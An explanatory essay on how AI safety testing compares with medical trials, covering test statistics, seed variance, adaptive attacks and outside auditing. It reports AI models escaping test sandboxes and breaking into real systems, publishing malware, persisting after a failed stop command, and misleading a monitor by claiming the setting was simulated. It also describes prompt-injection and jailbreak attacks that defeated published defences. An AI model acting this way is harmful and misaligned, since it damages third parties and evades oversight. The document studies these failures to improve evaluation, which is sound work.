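The adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last. It also narrows the new model's deficit to GPT-5 from 4.7 points to 1.2. OpenAI's reason for the change is sound, and it published both the adjusted and unadjusted figures. But it chose the new measure when it already had results for the older models, just as Sherman already had results when he suggested another way to count reconvictions.

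The company has dropped or replaced other tests too. It stopped using two tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning because the grading was unreliable, and two image tests because other tests covered the same harms. It also replaced its jailbreak test with a harder one, which a company looking only for flattering results would be unlikely to do. Each decision seems reasonable by itself, but when a developer drops a test, readers lose a comparison with older models unless the developer reruns those models on the replacement.

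A developer can also influence a test's result by choosing how much text and computation the model may use. OpenAI cites an AISI test of hacking ability in which scores rose by up to 59% when models could use ten times as much of both, and were still rising at the highest limit. A company that wanted its model to look harmless could set a low limit, as a drug company can choose the dose of a competing drug in a trial. OpenAI recommends high limits for capability tests. It also asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once with Codex, its own coding tool, because a more basic set-up may hide what a model can do.

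A judge model may also favour other models from the same company. Anthropic has tested whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of its system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias. This is good evidence that the label has little effect on the newer judges. But a judge with similar training may miss the same problems as the model it is rating, and researchers can't detect that by changing the label. They would need to compare the judge's ratings with those of people or another company's model.

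Outside assessments can also depend on the developer's choices. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. A developer may also decide who gets access, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release.

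The developers' best reply is that they publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 states that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and handles single harmful requests somewhat worse. It also reports that an outside tester found the model had used a flaw in its sandbox to read files elsewhere. Few doctors who published case series were so frank. But readers can't tell what a company left out. Erick Turner could count the unpublished antidepressant trials because the FDA had a record of them, and no comparable public register exists for AI developers' tests. The opportunity for bias is much the same as in medicine, but nobody has measured the bias in developers' tests.

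### Several safeguards at once

A patient who starts a drug, a diet and psychotherapy in the same month can't tell which one helped. Similarly, users of a released AI model can't tell which safeguard worked. To prevent cyberattacks with GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI trains the model to refuse, screens its answers with two other models, investigates suspicious accounts and limits some abilities to verified users. If few attacks follow, any of these measures could be responsible, or attackers may have preferred another company's model.

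OpenAI's tests of its safeguards against biological misuse give some evidence of what each layer contributes. Experts who kept trying could get the model to give harmful answers, but a separate classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, identified the most serious of these attacks. So refusal training alone was not enough, and the classifier added some protection. In the final version, the combined safeguards blocked all the serious attacks that the experts had found and OpenAI had verified, but this is weaker evidence about how they would handle new attacks.

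Developers can reply that they combine safeguards on purpose, because any one of them may fail. Whether this works depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same requests. Suppose that a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a monitor catches 90%. If their failures are unrelated, the share that gets past both is

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

If the requests that get past the model are the same ones that get past the monitor, the share of requests that gets past both is 10%. A developer that tests each safeguard alone would get the same two figures whether or not the failures overlap, so it also has to test them together.

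Some layers can weaken each other. The first of OpenAI's two screening models only checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity, and sends those that do to the second. If the first sends on 90% of dangerous conversations and the second blocks 90% of those, together they block only 81%.

A released product therefore closely resembles the patient on three treatments. The resemblance is weaker in the laboratory, where a developer can switch safeguards off one at a time, as Anthropic did with the instructions in its sandbox test.

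### Models that are soon out of date

Moniz followed many of his lobotomy patients for only a few weeks. AI developers often have little more time to study a model before they replace it. Apollo Research lists seven OpenAI models it assessed from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, an average of one every eight weeks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks after version 5.1.

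Outside evaluators may have to assess a model that is still changing. METR's published observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern an early version of the model. METR later did a broader study of AI research at Anthropic, using much more internal information.

To make up for the lack of follow-up, OpenAI tries to predict how a new model will behave in use. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.4, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's answers might break its rules on harassment before any other safeguard acted. This method is closer to real use than an invented test, but people may ask a new model for different things. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates sometimes have significant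 biases.

A short follow-up matters less if the next model is similar, because developers can keep learning from the old one. But they may find a serious problem only after they have relied on the earlier result. The fourth of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic discovered it in August, about six months after releasing Opus 4.6. By September, the company had raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty such incidents had created.

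## How does testing a model differ from treating a patient?

A doctor cannot both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated at the same time. A developer can test identical copies of a model with and without a safeguard, because a model is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy exactly. This allows a closer comparison than a drug trial can make between different patients. But attackers study safeguards and look for ways around them, which an illness cannot do, and developers keep changing their products after testing, while a pill stays the same after its trial. The worst harms from AI may also be so rare that a test with no failures is weak evidence of safety.

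### Exact copies as a control group

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a change to a model's training as the difference between two average outcomes:

τ = E[y(a)] − E[y(∅)]

Here y(a) is the model's score with the change, y(∅) is its score without it, and E is the average over any randomness in the result. A developer that adds a safeguard such as a filter to a finished model can observe both scores for every request.

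This makes tests much more efficient. In the invented back-pain trial, researchers needed about 1,500 patients in each group to detect a rise from 55% to 60%. Suppose that a developer wants to detect the same rise in how often a model answers safely, and sends identical requests to the model with and without a filter. Most requests will have the same result both times. If only the filtered version is safe on 7% of requests and only the unfiltered version is safe on 2%, the standard error of the difference over n requests is

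√((0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05²) / n)

The developer then needs only about 275 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, because hard requests are hard for both versions.

Doctors sometimes run crossover trials, in which each patient gets both treatments in turn. But the illness may change between treatments, and the first treatment may have lasting effects. A fresh copy of a model has no memory of earlier tests, and a model doesn't improve on its own while its weights stay the same. Its answers to the same request vary because it picks its words partly by chance, but a developer can measure that variation by repeating the request.

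Researchers can even return a model to an earlier moment and change one thing. Anthropic did this after Claude Opus 4.7, whose task was to attack a fictional company in a cybersecurity test, found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original transcript, with different information added:

| Information added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real system |
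|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference. Most of the remaining 23% only read pages or data. A doctor can't go back and treat the same heart attack with a different drug.

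Anthropic also ran its monitors on old transcripts to see what they would have caught. One monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to the public internet during a test. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, the same monitor flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and this had persuaded the monitor, another Claude model.

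These experiments are limited because a restarted model starts with everything already in the transcript, so it may be partly continuing harmful behaviour that it would not have begun. In the longer reruns, Anthropic also used a Claude model to invent the responses of outside systems, which may not have been realistic. The original runs took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, which is still much faster than waiting months for patients to recover.

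### Why 10,000 answers can be a single case

Suppose a doctor gives a drug to one patient and measures her blood pressure 10,000 times. The doctor will know that patient's blood pressure precisely but learn little about how the drug affects other people. Statisticians call it pseudoreplication when researchers count such measurements as independent cases. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes the result as "one experimental unit, observed a million times".

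Developers can make this mistake with a training method because training involves chance. The model's settings usually start at random values, and it sees its examples in a random order. Repeating the training with a different random seed, the number that determines these choices, produces a different model. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguished between a trained model and the procedure that produced it. They trained BERT, an early language model, 25 times. The original BERT had scored higher than all 25 on one test and lower than all 25 on another, though small differences in the training may explain part of this.

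*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains that what counts as a case depends on the question. An evaluator can count requests as cases to find out how often a particular model gives harmful answers, but has to count training runs to find out whether a training method makes models safer. The first question matters more for a model than for a single patient, because millions of people may use the same model. But a developer that plans to use the training method on its next model needs to know whether the method makes models safer.

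Several recent experiments show how much can change between training runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a model three times with each of two kinds of reward, then measured how far its behaviour depended on its reasoning:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| For faithful reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

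Each of these results was statistically significant when the researchers looked at that run alone. A team that trained only once with the accuracy reward could therefore have reported a clear positive or negative effect, depending on the seed.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points across three training runs of the same recipe, more than it changed with any improvement the researchers had tried. One extra run overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Other results hardly changed. For example, the model consistently reasoned in Greek, as intended, in all three runs. So a developer has to repeat the training to find out which measures are unstable.

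Safety results can also vary between runs. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training a model to answer in a certain style also made it give more stereotyped answers. Across three seeds, the increase was 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. The largest increase was more than twice the smallest, and only the largest was clearly distinguishable from zero.

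More answers from the same model cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. Suppose that chance in training typically moves a model's safety score by 3 percentage points, and that a developer trains k models with a safety method and k without it. If each model answers n requests and about half the answers are safe, the standard error of the difference, in percentage points, is

√(2 × 3² / k + 2 × 50² / (k × n))

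With one model of each kind and 10,000 answers from each, the standard error is 4.3 points. Collecting a million answers from each lowers it only to 4.2. With five models of each kind and 2,000 answers from each, it falls to 2.0, although the total number of answers is the same as in the first case.

The models that matter most are the most expensive to train repeatedly. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of AISI studied methods that train a model to agree with itself. Because of the cost, they used five seeds for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters but only one for models with 70 billion. König and colleagues note that developers can often afford to train their largest models only once.

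Developers can experiment on small models instead, much as drug companies experiment on mice. König and colleagues cite a case in which researchers accurately predicted a large model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But they also cite work in which conclusions about which training data to use no longer held when other training settings changed. Experiments on small models will also miss any dangerous behaviour that appears only in large ones.

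Anthropic had to use this kind of evidence to choose between two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on tasks meant to teach respect for limits, including some that were impossible to do legitimately, where the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. The second was not trained on these tasks, and its training also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no bigger than the differences Anthropic had seen between past training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

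That comparison was inconclusive, like the back-pain trial with 100 patients in each group. It did not show that the practice tasks were useless, and Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Both came from the same half-trained model, so differences in earlier training cannot explain the gap. But Anthropic reports only one model of each kind, so chance in the later training could still explain part of it.

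### Attackers adapt and products change

Some diseases adapt to treatment, as bacteria do when they evolve resistance to antibiotics, but they don't adapt deliberately. People who want a safeguard to fail can study it, try to defeat it, learn from the result and tell others what worked.

This changes the meaning of a failure rate. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to ask for dangerous information and a safeguard fails on 10 of them. A tester who picks requests at random will measure a failure rate of 0.1%. An attacker who tries them in random order will need an average of about 900 attempts to find one that works, and can then use it every time. The safeguard's failure rate against that attacker rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%, although the model hasn't changed.

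The failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the tester. As Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, it also depends on how people attack, what counts as harmful and how the tester chooses requests. A test with no failures sets no limit on the failure rate for a different mix of requests unless there is reason to think the two mixes are alike. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user requests and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. But most of the real requests were ordinary, so the test prompts could still be close to what attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

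*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which an attack began only after a system had passed its assessment. The researchers gave a simulated banking assistant the same assessment history in two branches, then randomly chose one to receive hidden instructions to send money to an attacker or change a password. In a first round with four banking tasks, they recorded six violations with the attack and none without it. In a second round with the other twelve tasks, the attack caused about two extra violations in every sequence of four tasks. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an old and small model, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. But the good assessment result did not predict the violations, because the assessment had not included the attack. The attack text was also fixed, and a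 person who could revise it after each failure might have done more damage.

A model can also change after it is tested. Developers give models new tools, rewrite their instructions and connect them to new sources of data. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, advises developers to reassess their safeguards after any such change. A patient's circumstances change too, but a drug company can't quickly replace the drug and keep the old trial results.

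If a model's weights are public, users can change the model itself. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that harmfulness rose substantially in every case when researchers fine-tuned open models, or trained them further. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, the same training procedure could produce a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82. Someone who tested only the original model would have missed the whole increase.

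An agent can also change its approach during a test. Lu points out that, unlike ordinary software, it can respond to a failed test case by planning again, trying another tool or looking for an unexpected route to its goal. Earlier steps in a long run can affect its behavior too. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems Mythos 5 was allowed to touch, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. A short test might therefore overestimate how well an instruction works over many hours.

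### How much a clean result can prove

A developer that finds no failures has still learned something, and the amount is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model fails on a share p of requests, and that each request is an independent trial, so that one result reveals nothing about the next beyond what p does. The chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

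(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the statistical rule of three implies that its true failure rate on requests of that kind could still be as high as about 0.57%. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

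The upper bound doesn't show how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur calculates that with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. If the two hypotheses are a higher failure rate p₁ and a lower one p₀, the likelihood ratio for no failures is

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A reader multiplies the odds of the higher rate by this number. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, and a ratio near 0 almost rules out the higher rate. Suppose that a company claims to have halved its model's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, and finds no failures in 520 requests:

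(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

A reader who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. Passing the test is almost no evidence for the company's claim, because a model with either rate would probably have passed.

Tests of this size work much better for common failures. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, each clean trial multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.99 / 0.995, or about 0.995. That seems tiny, but it accumulates:

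(0.99 / 0.995)¹³⁸ ≈ 0.50

(0.99 / 0.995)⁴⁵⁸ ≈ 0.10

A run of 138 trials without a failure halves the odds of the higher rate, and 458 cut them to a tenth. After 520, a reader who began by giving the higher rate a 50% probability would give it 7%. Such tests therefore provide useful evidence about failures that happen once in a hundred requests, contrary to the view that they are all worthless.

Even one failure can be reassuring if failures were supposed to be common. The likelihood ratios for 520 requests are:

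| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

Suppose a test of 520 requests is used to decide between two possible failure rates, one twice the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a model with the higher rate should fail about five times, so a single failure favours the lower rate. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, a test with no failures barely changes the odds, while a single failure almost doubles the odds of the higher rate.

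How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the clean result has to cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 100. That requires 915 requests when the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. A developer can send a model 92,097 requests far more easily than a drug company can recruit that many patients.

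Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can change the odds within a given budget. If a developer can afford 100,000 requests, a clean result can halve the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is above about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. Nobody knows whether the most catastrophic failures occur more or less often than that. Kaur argues that if they occur less often, developers should stop building larger tests of this kind and look for other kinds of evidence.

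Better attackers can provide such evidence. Suppose that an expert campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.11

One failed campaign therefore divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. About 4,400 clean requests would have the same effect when the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign would also break 85% of the safe models, its failure would cut the odds by only about a third. A developer can estimate the 90% figure by running the campaign against a model it knows is unsafe. Kaur finds that companies often build such models but almost never publish the campaign's success rate against them.

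All these calculations assume independent trials, and real tests often violate that assumption. Test writers produce many prompts by rewording a few originals, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A common correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. As a rough guide, the upper bound then rises from about 0.6% to 2%. Repeated answers to one prompt can be even more alike. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that counting answers separately would have made one of its samples look more than 100 times as large as it was.

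If an expert makes 100 attempts and learns from each one, those attempts are also a single campaign rather than 100 independent trials. Evaluation awareness may violate independence most severely. If a model behaves well because it recognises the whole test, all 520 clean answers have one common cause, and adding more prompts of the same kind would not help.

### What a single incident can prove

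In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, and by September it had disclosed the four break-ins by Claude models. The faulty internet connection behind them came from a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner company that built the tests.

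Opus 4.7 downloaded users' data from the company it had mistaken for its target and deleted a user's account. Mythos 5 published its malicious software on PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems installed it. One of those systems leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and repeatedly tried to give up, but the stop command did not work, and it then broke into another organisation's machine.

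One such case is enough to show that a harm is possible, just as one working attack shows that a safeguard can fail. Kaur expresses this as another likelihood ratio. If investigators would wrongly confirm a harmful ability only 1% of the time, a confirmed case multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by up to 100. These cases also had transcripts and real victims, so a false alarm is very unlikely.

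The incidents are much worse evidence of how often such attacks happen. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the first three incidents occurred in 6 of 141,006 runs:

6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.004%

Dividing the six attacks by the 141,006 runs does not give the risk that a Claude model will attack somebody if it gets the chance. A model could have obtained internet access in all of those runs, but in many it may never have come across a real system. Four of the six attacks were repeats of one test with the same model and the same victim, so they are not independent cases. The count also leaves out the fourth incident, which the first search missed.

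Anthropic later built simulated tests that recreated the conditions of the incidents and gave the model a task it could not complete within the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The 82% is about 20,000 times the 0.004%, and neither figure measures the rate in ordinary use. The simulation included an AI auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real work. Ordinary users also don't usually instruct a model to carry out a cyberattack, and they use it with safeguards that Anthropic had switched off for these tests.

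Single cases are just as unreliable for comparing models. In July, Anthropic noted that its newest model, an internal research model, was the only one of the three to stop after identifying its target as real. Anthropic warned that this was not a controlled comparison, but thought the pattern fitted the idea that more advanced models respond better, and found it somewhat encouraging. When Anthropic then reran the model from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again in only about 5.5% of the reruns, so the original restraint was probably luck. A doctor whose patient recovers unexpectedly cannot rerun the illness to make the same check.

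Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a biased way. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

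In an incident that AISI reported in August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access, so the faulty internet connection was not essential either. Anthropic distinguishes its own incidents from this one.

Case reports can also show developers what they forgot to test. Anthropic's pre-release checks had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted systems, but Anthropic has now added one.

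## What have outsiders found when they re-tested developers' safety methods?

In the best-known re-test, outside researchers broke most of the published defences they tested. Other outsiders have confirmed some of what developers reported. Nobody seems to have counted both kinds of result, so AI has no equivalent of the reversal rates from medical journals.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the closest parallel to the trials that overturned therapies. It re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and put far more effort into them, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. They checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only exploited flaws in the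 scoring.

Many of the defences came from academics, so the result is evidence about inventors who test their own methods, not only about companies. Academics want their methods to work too, but another, simpler explanation is that inventors usually fix any weakness they think of before publishing. They are then left testing the defence against attacks it already stops.

A control group would not have revealed this problem. If a defence cuts the success rate of a standard set of attacks from 60% to 1%, an ablation will correctly show that the defence caused the 59-point drop. The defence may still be useless against an attacker who changes approach after each failure. Resistance to old attacks was a surrogate outcome, as the suppression of extra heartbeats was for the heart-rhythm drugs.

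Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They refuted the claim that these defences resist determined attackers. A defence that turns a minute's work into a day's might still deter most people, but they did not measure this.

Companies' safeguards have failed outside tests too. OpenAI reports that AISI found a general weakness in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and that AISI could not check whether OpenAI's later changes worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

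### Repeating a test or trying a different one

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, writes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders can confirm a developer's work or examine the same claim with their own methods. To confirm the work, they might rerun the developer's tests, review their design, or check whether the conclusions follow from the results.

Nasr and colleagues tested two of the defences with both a standard set of attacks and attacks adapted to the defences. The standard attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. An outsider who ran only the standard attacks would have found both defences excellent.

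Repeating a test is still worthwhile because it can uncover coding mistakes, biased scoring, or results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt. Conflicting results are also easier to interpret when the outsider and the developer use the same test. If the outsider uses a new method and disagrees with the developer, one of them may have made a mistake, or the two tests may have measured different things.

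Outsiders cannot always repeat a developer's tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one such case. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with public weights, OpenAI trained it further for harmful uses to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the big AI companies had the equipment to do the same, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. It changed its procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. However, the Frontier Model Forum points out that such a review cannot catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the tests.

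### Results that supported the developer

AISI and Anthropic both found in testing that newer Claude models behave better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about why. Apollo Research found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the earlier models Apollo compared it with. Evaluation awareness was a problem in both Apollo's tests and OpenAI's.

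OpenAI also reports that outside experts ran several campaigns against GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and that the final version blocked every verified serious attack from those campaigns. But OpenAI had used the campaigns to check successive versions of the safeguards, so this result is weaker support than it sounds. The inventors of the 12 defences could also have said their methods stopped the attacks they knew about.

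Other confirmations concern only what a model can do. AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the security company Irregular all found GPT-5.5 better at cyberattacks than earlier OpenAI models, as OpenAI had. That is good evidence that OpenAI had not hidden the improvement, but it is not evidence of whether the safeguards work.

These examples can't be combined with the 12 defences to give a failure rate. Nasr and colleagues chose well-known defences that covered a wide range of techniques, and did not draw them at random from all published defences or from the safeguards that companies use. Even if they had, 12 is a small sample. They broke all 12 at least substantially, and the lowest true rate of breakable defences that fits this result reasonably well is

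0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%

Selective publication adds a further bias. A researcher who breaks a defence has an interesting paper, but one who can't break it may suspect that she didn't try hard enough, and so not publish. Suppose outsiders re-test 100 safety methods and break 40. If they publish 36 of those 40 results and 12 of the other 60, readers will see a failure rate of 36 / 48, or 75%, when the true rate is 40%.

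Tests commissioned by a developer may have the opposite bias. The developer can fix a weakness before release and report only that the final version passed, or leave an awkward finding out of its system card. Both biases probably exist, but nobody has measured them.

### How independent are the outsiders?

Anyone can test a model after its release, but only the developer can give access before release. The developer therefore chooses most of the outsiders whose results could affect the decision to release. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared these arrangements at eight companies for models released in 2025, partly from the companies' survey answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports how long outside testers had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

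| Company and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI and Apollo Research | A week or less | Testers, after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Two to three weeks | OpenAI approves work done before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Google's staff wrote the reports |
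| xAI, Grok-4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | Testers, after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government institute | Not stated | Testers, after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Long access alone is not enough. xAI reported the longest period of access but didn't name its testers, so readers can't judge their work. One of OpenAI's nine organisations was a team at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

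Across the industry, outside testers' access ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or rerun failed tests, so they rely on existing methods. This is a serious limitation because the 12 defences looked strong until somebody took the time to adapt attacks to them. Longer access causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model during testing, so the testers may end up assessing a version that nobody will use.

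Testers also differ in how much access they have. Most can send requests and read the answers, and some can switch off filters or use a version without harmlessness training. Few can examine the model's internal activity or train it further, although both methods can expose abilities that ordinary requests miss. Developers have good reason to be cautious, because a tester with deep access could leak trade secrets or details that would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of this risk with controlled access and legal agreements, as other industries do.

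Outside evaluators' access has improved in some respects. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning, and Apollo needed that access to discover how often suspicion of being tested appeared in GPT-5.5's reasoning. OpenAI also assured METR that its findings on GPT-5 did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance is useful, but METR would have learned more from the results themselves.

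OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the result. This rules out the crudest kind of influence, but assessors still have an interest in being invited back. Sponsorship seems to affect drug trials even though sponsors rarely pay for a particular finding.

OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish to protect confidential information and check the facts. Its contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so an assessor needs written permission to publish results from them. METR has published a full report on GPT-5 under these terms. But a reader who sees no critical report can't tell whether the assessors found no problems or OpenAI withheld its approval.

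A recent experiment removed one reason for distrust. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure part of Google's computers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Google could not see the test questions and AVERI could not see the model's weights. This kept Google from preparing the model for the questions without exposing the weights to a leak. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

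AVERI calls this a double-blind evaluation, but the term means something different in medicine. The graders knew which model they were testing, so their expectations could still affect the results. The method also doesn't prevent the model from detecting a test.

AVERI's own funding shows how hard it is to be completely independent. According to Fortune (2026), its backers include the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a market for audits, and current and former employees of AI developers, but none of their executives.

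### Who should choose the auditor?

Some reformers want governments to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check AI developers. Under the model described in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government would set the required level of safety, and competing organisations of experts would verify whether AI systems reach it. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the model, argues that the model keeps the developer, the tester and the standard-setter separate.

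Supporters think legislators understand AI less well than the companies do, and that any detailed rules legislators wrote would soon be out of date. In Fortune (2026), Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield compare AI companies with drug companies, which don't have the final say on whether their trial results justify approval.

A drug company can't choose which regulator will judge its trial, but under most of these plans an AI developer would choose and pay its verifier. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that this would give verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. Competition among verifiers could make this worse, because a developer that expects to fail with a strict one can hire another.

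The government could withdraw a lax verifier's licence only if officials could recognise lax work, which requires some of the expertise that the proposal assumes they lack. It might be better for the government to assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. Verifiers would still be private and specialised, but developers could no longer choose a lenient one.

Verifiers also need a standard to check against. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for federal rules, objects that experts have not agreed on how to evaluate the most serious risks, such as loss of control over AI. Under that framework, CAISI would develop the methods later, together with the companies it was measuring. Even an honest licensed verifier could apply a test that predicts little about real harm.

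LawAI prefers mandatory liability insurance because an insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay when something goes wrong, whereas a lenient verifier may lose nothing. LawAI also argues that insurers may invest in safety when individual customers would not. For example, fireproofing one house also protects the houses around it, and a company that insures the whole street benefits from all of that protection.

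Insurers can do this only if they can assess the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the customers' safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never built a system for verifying their customers' security.

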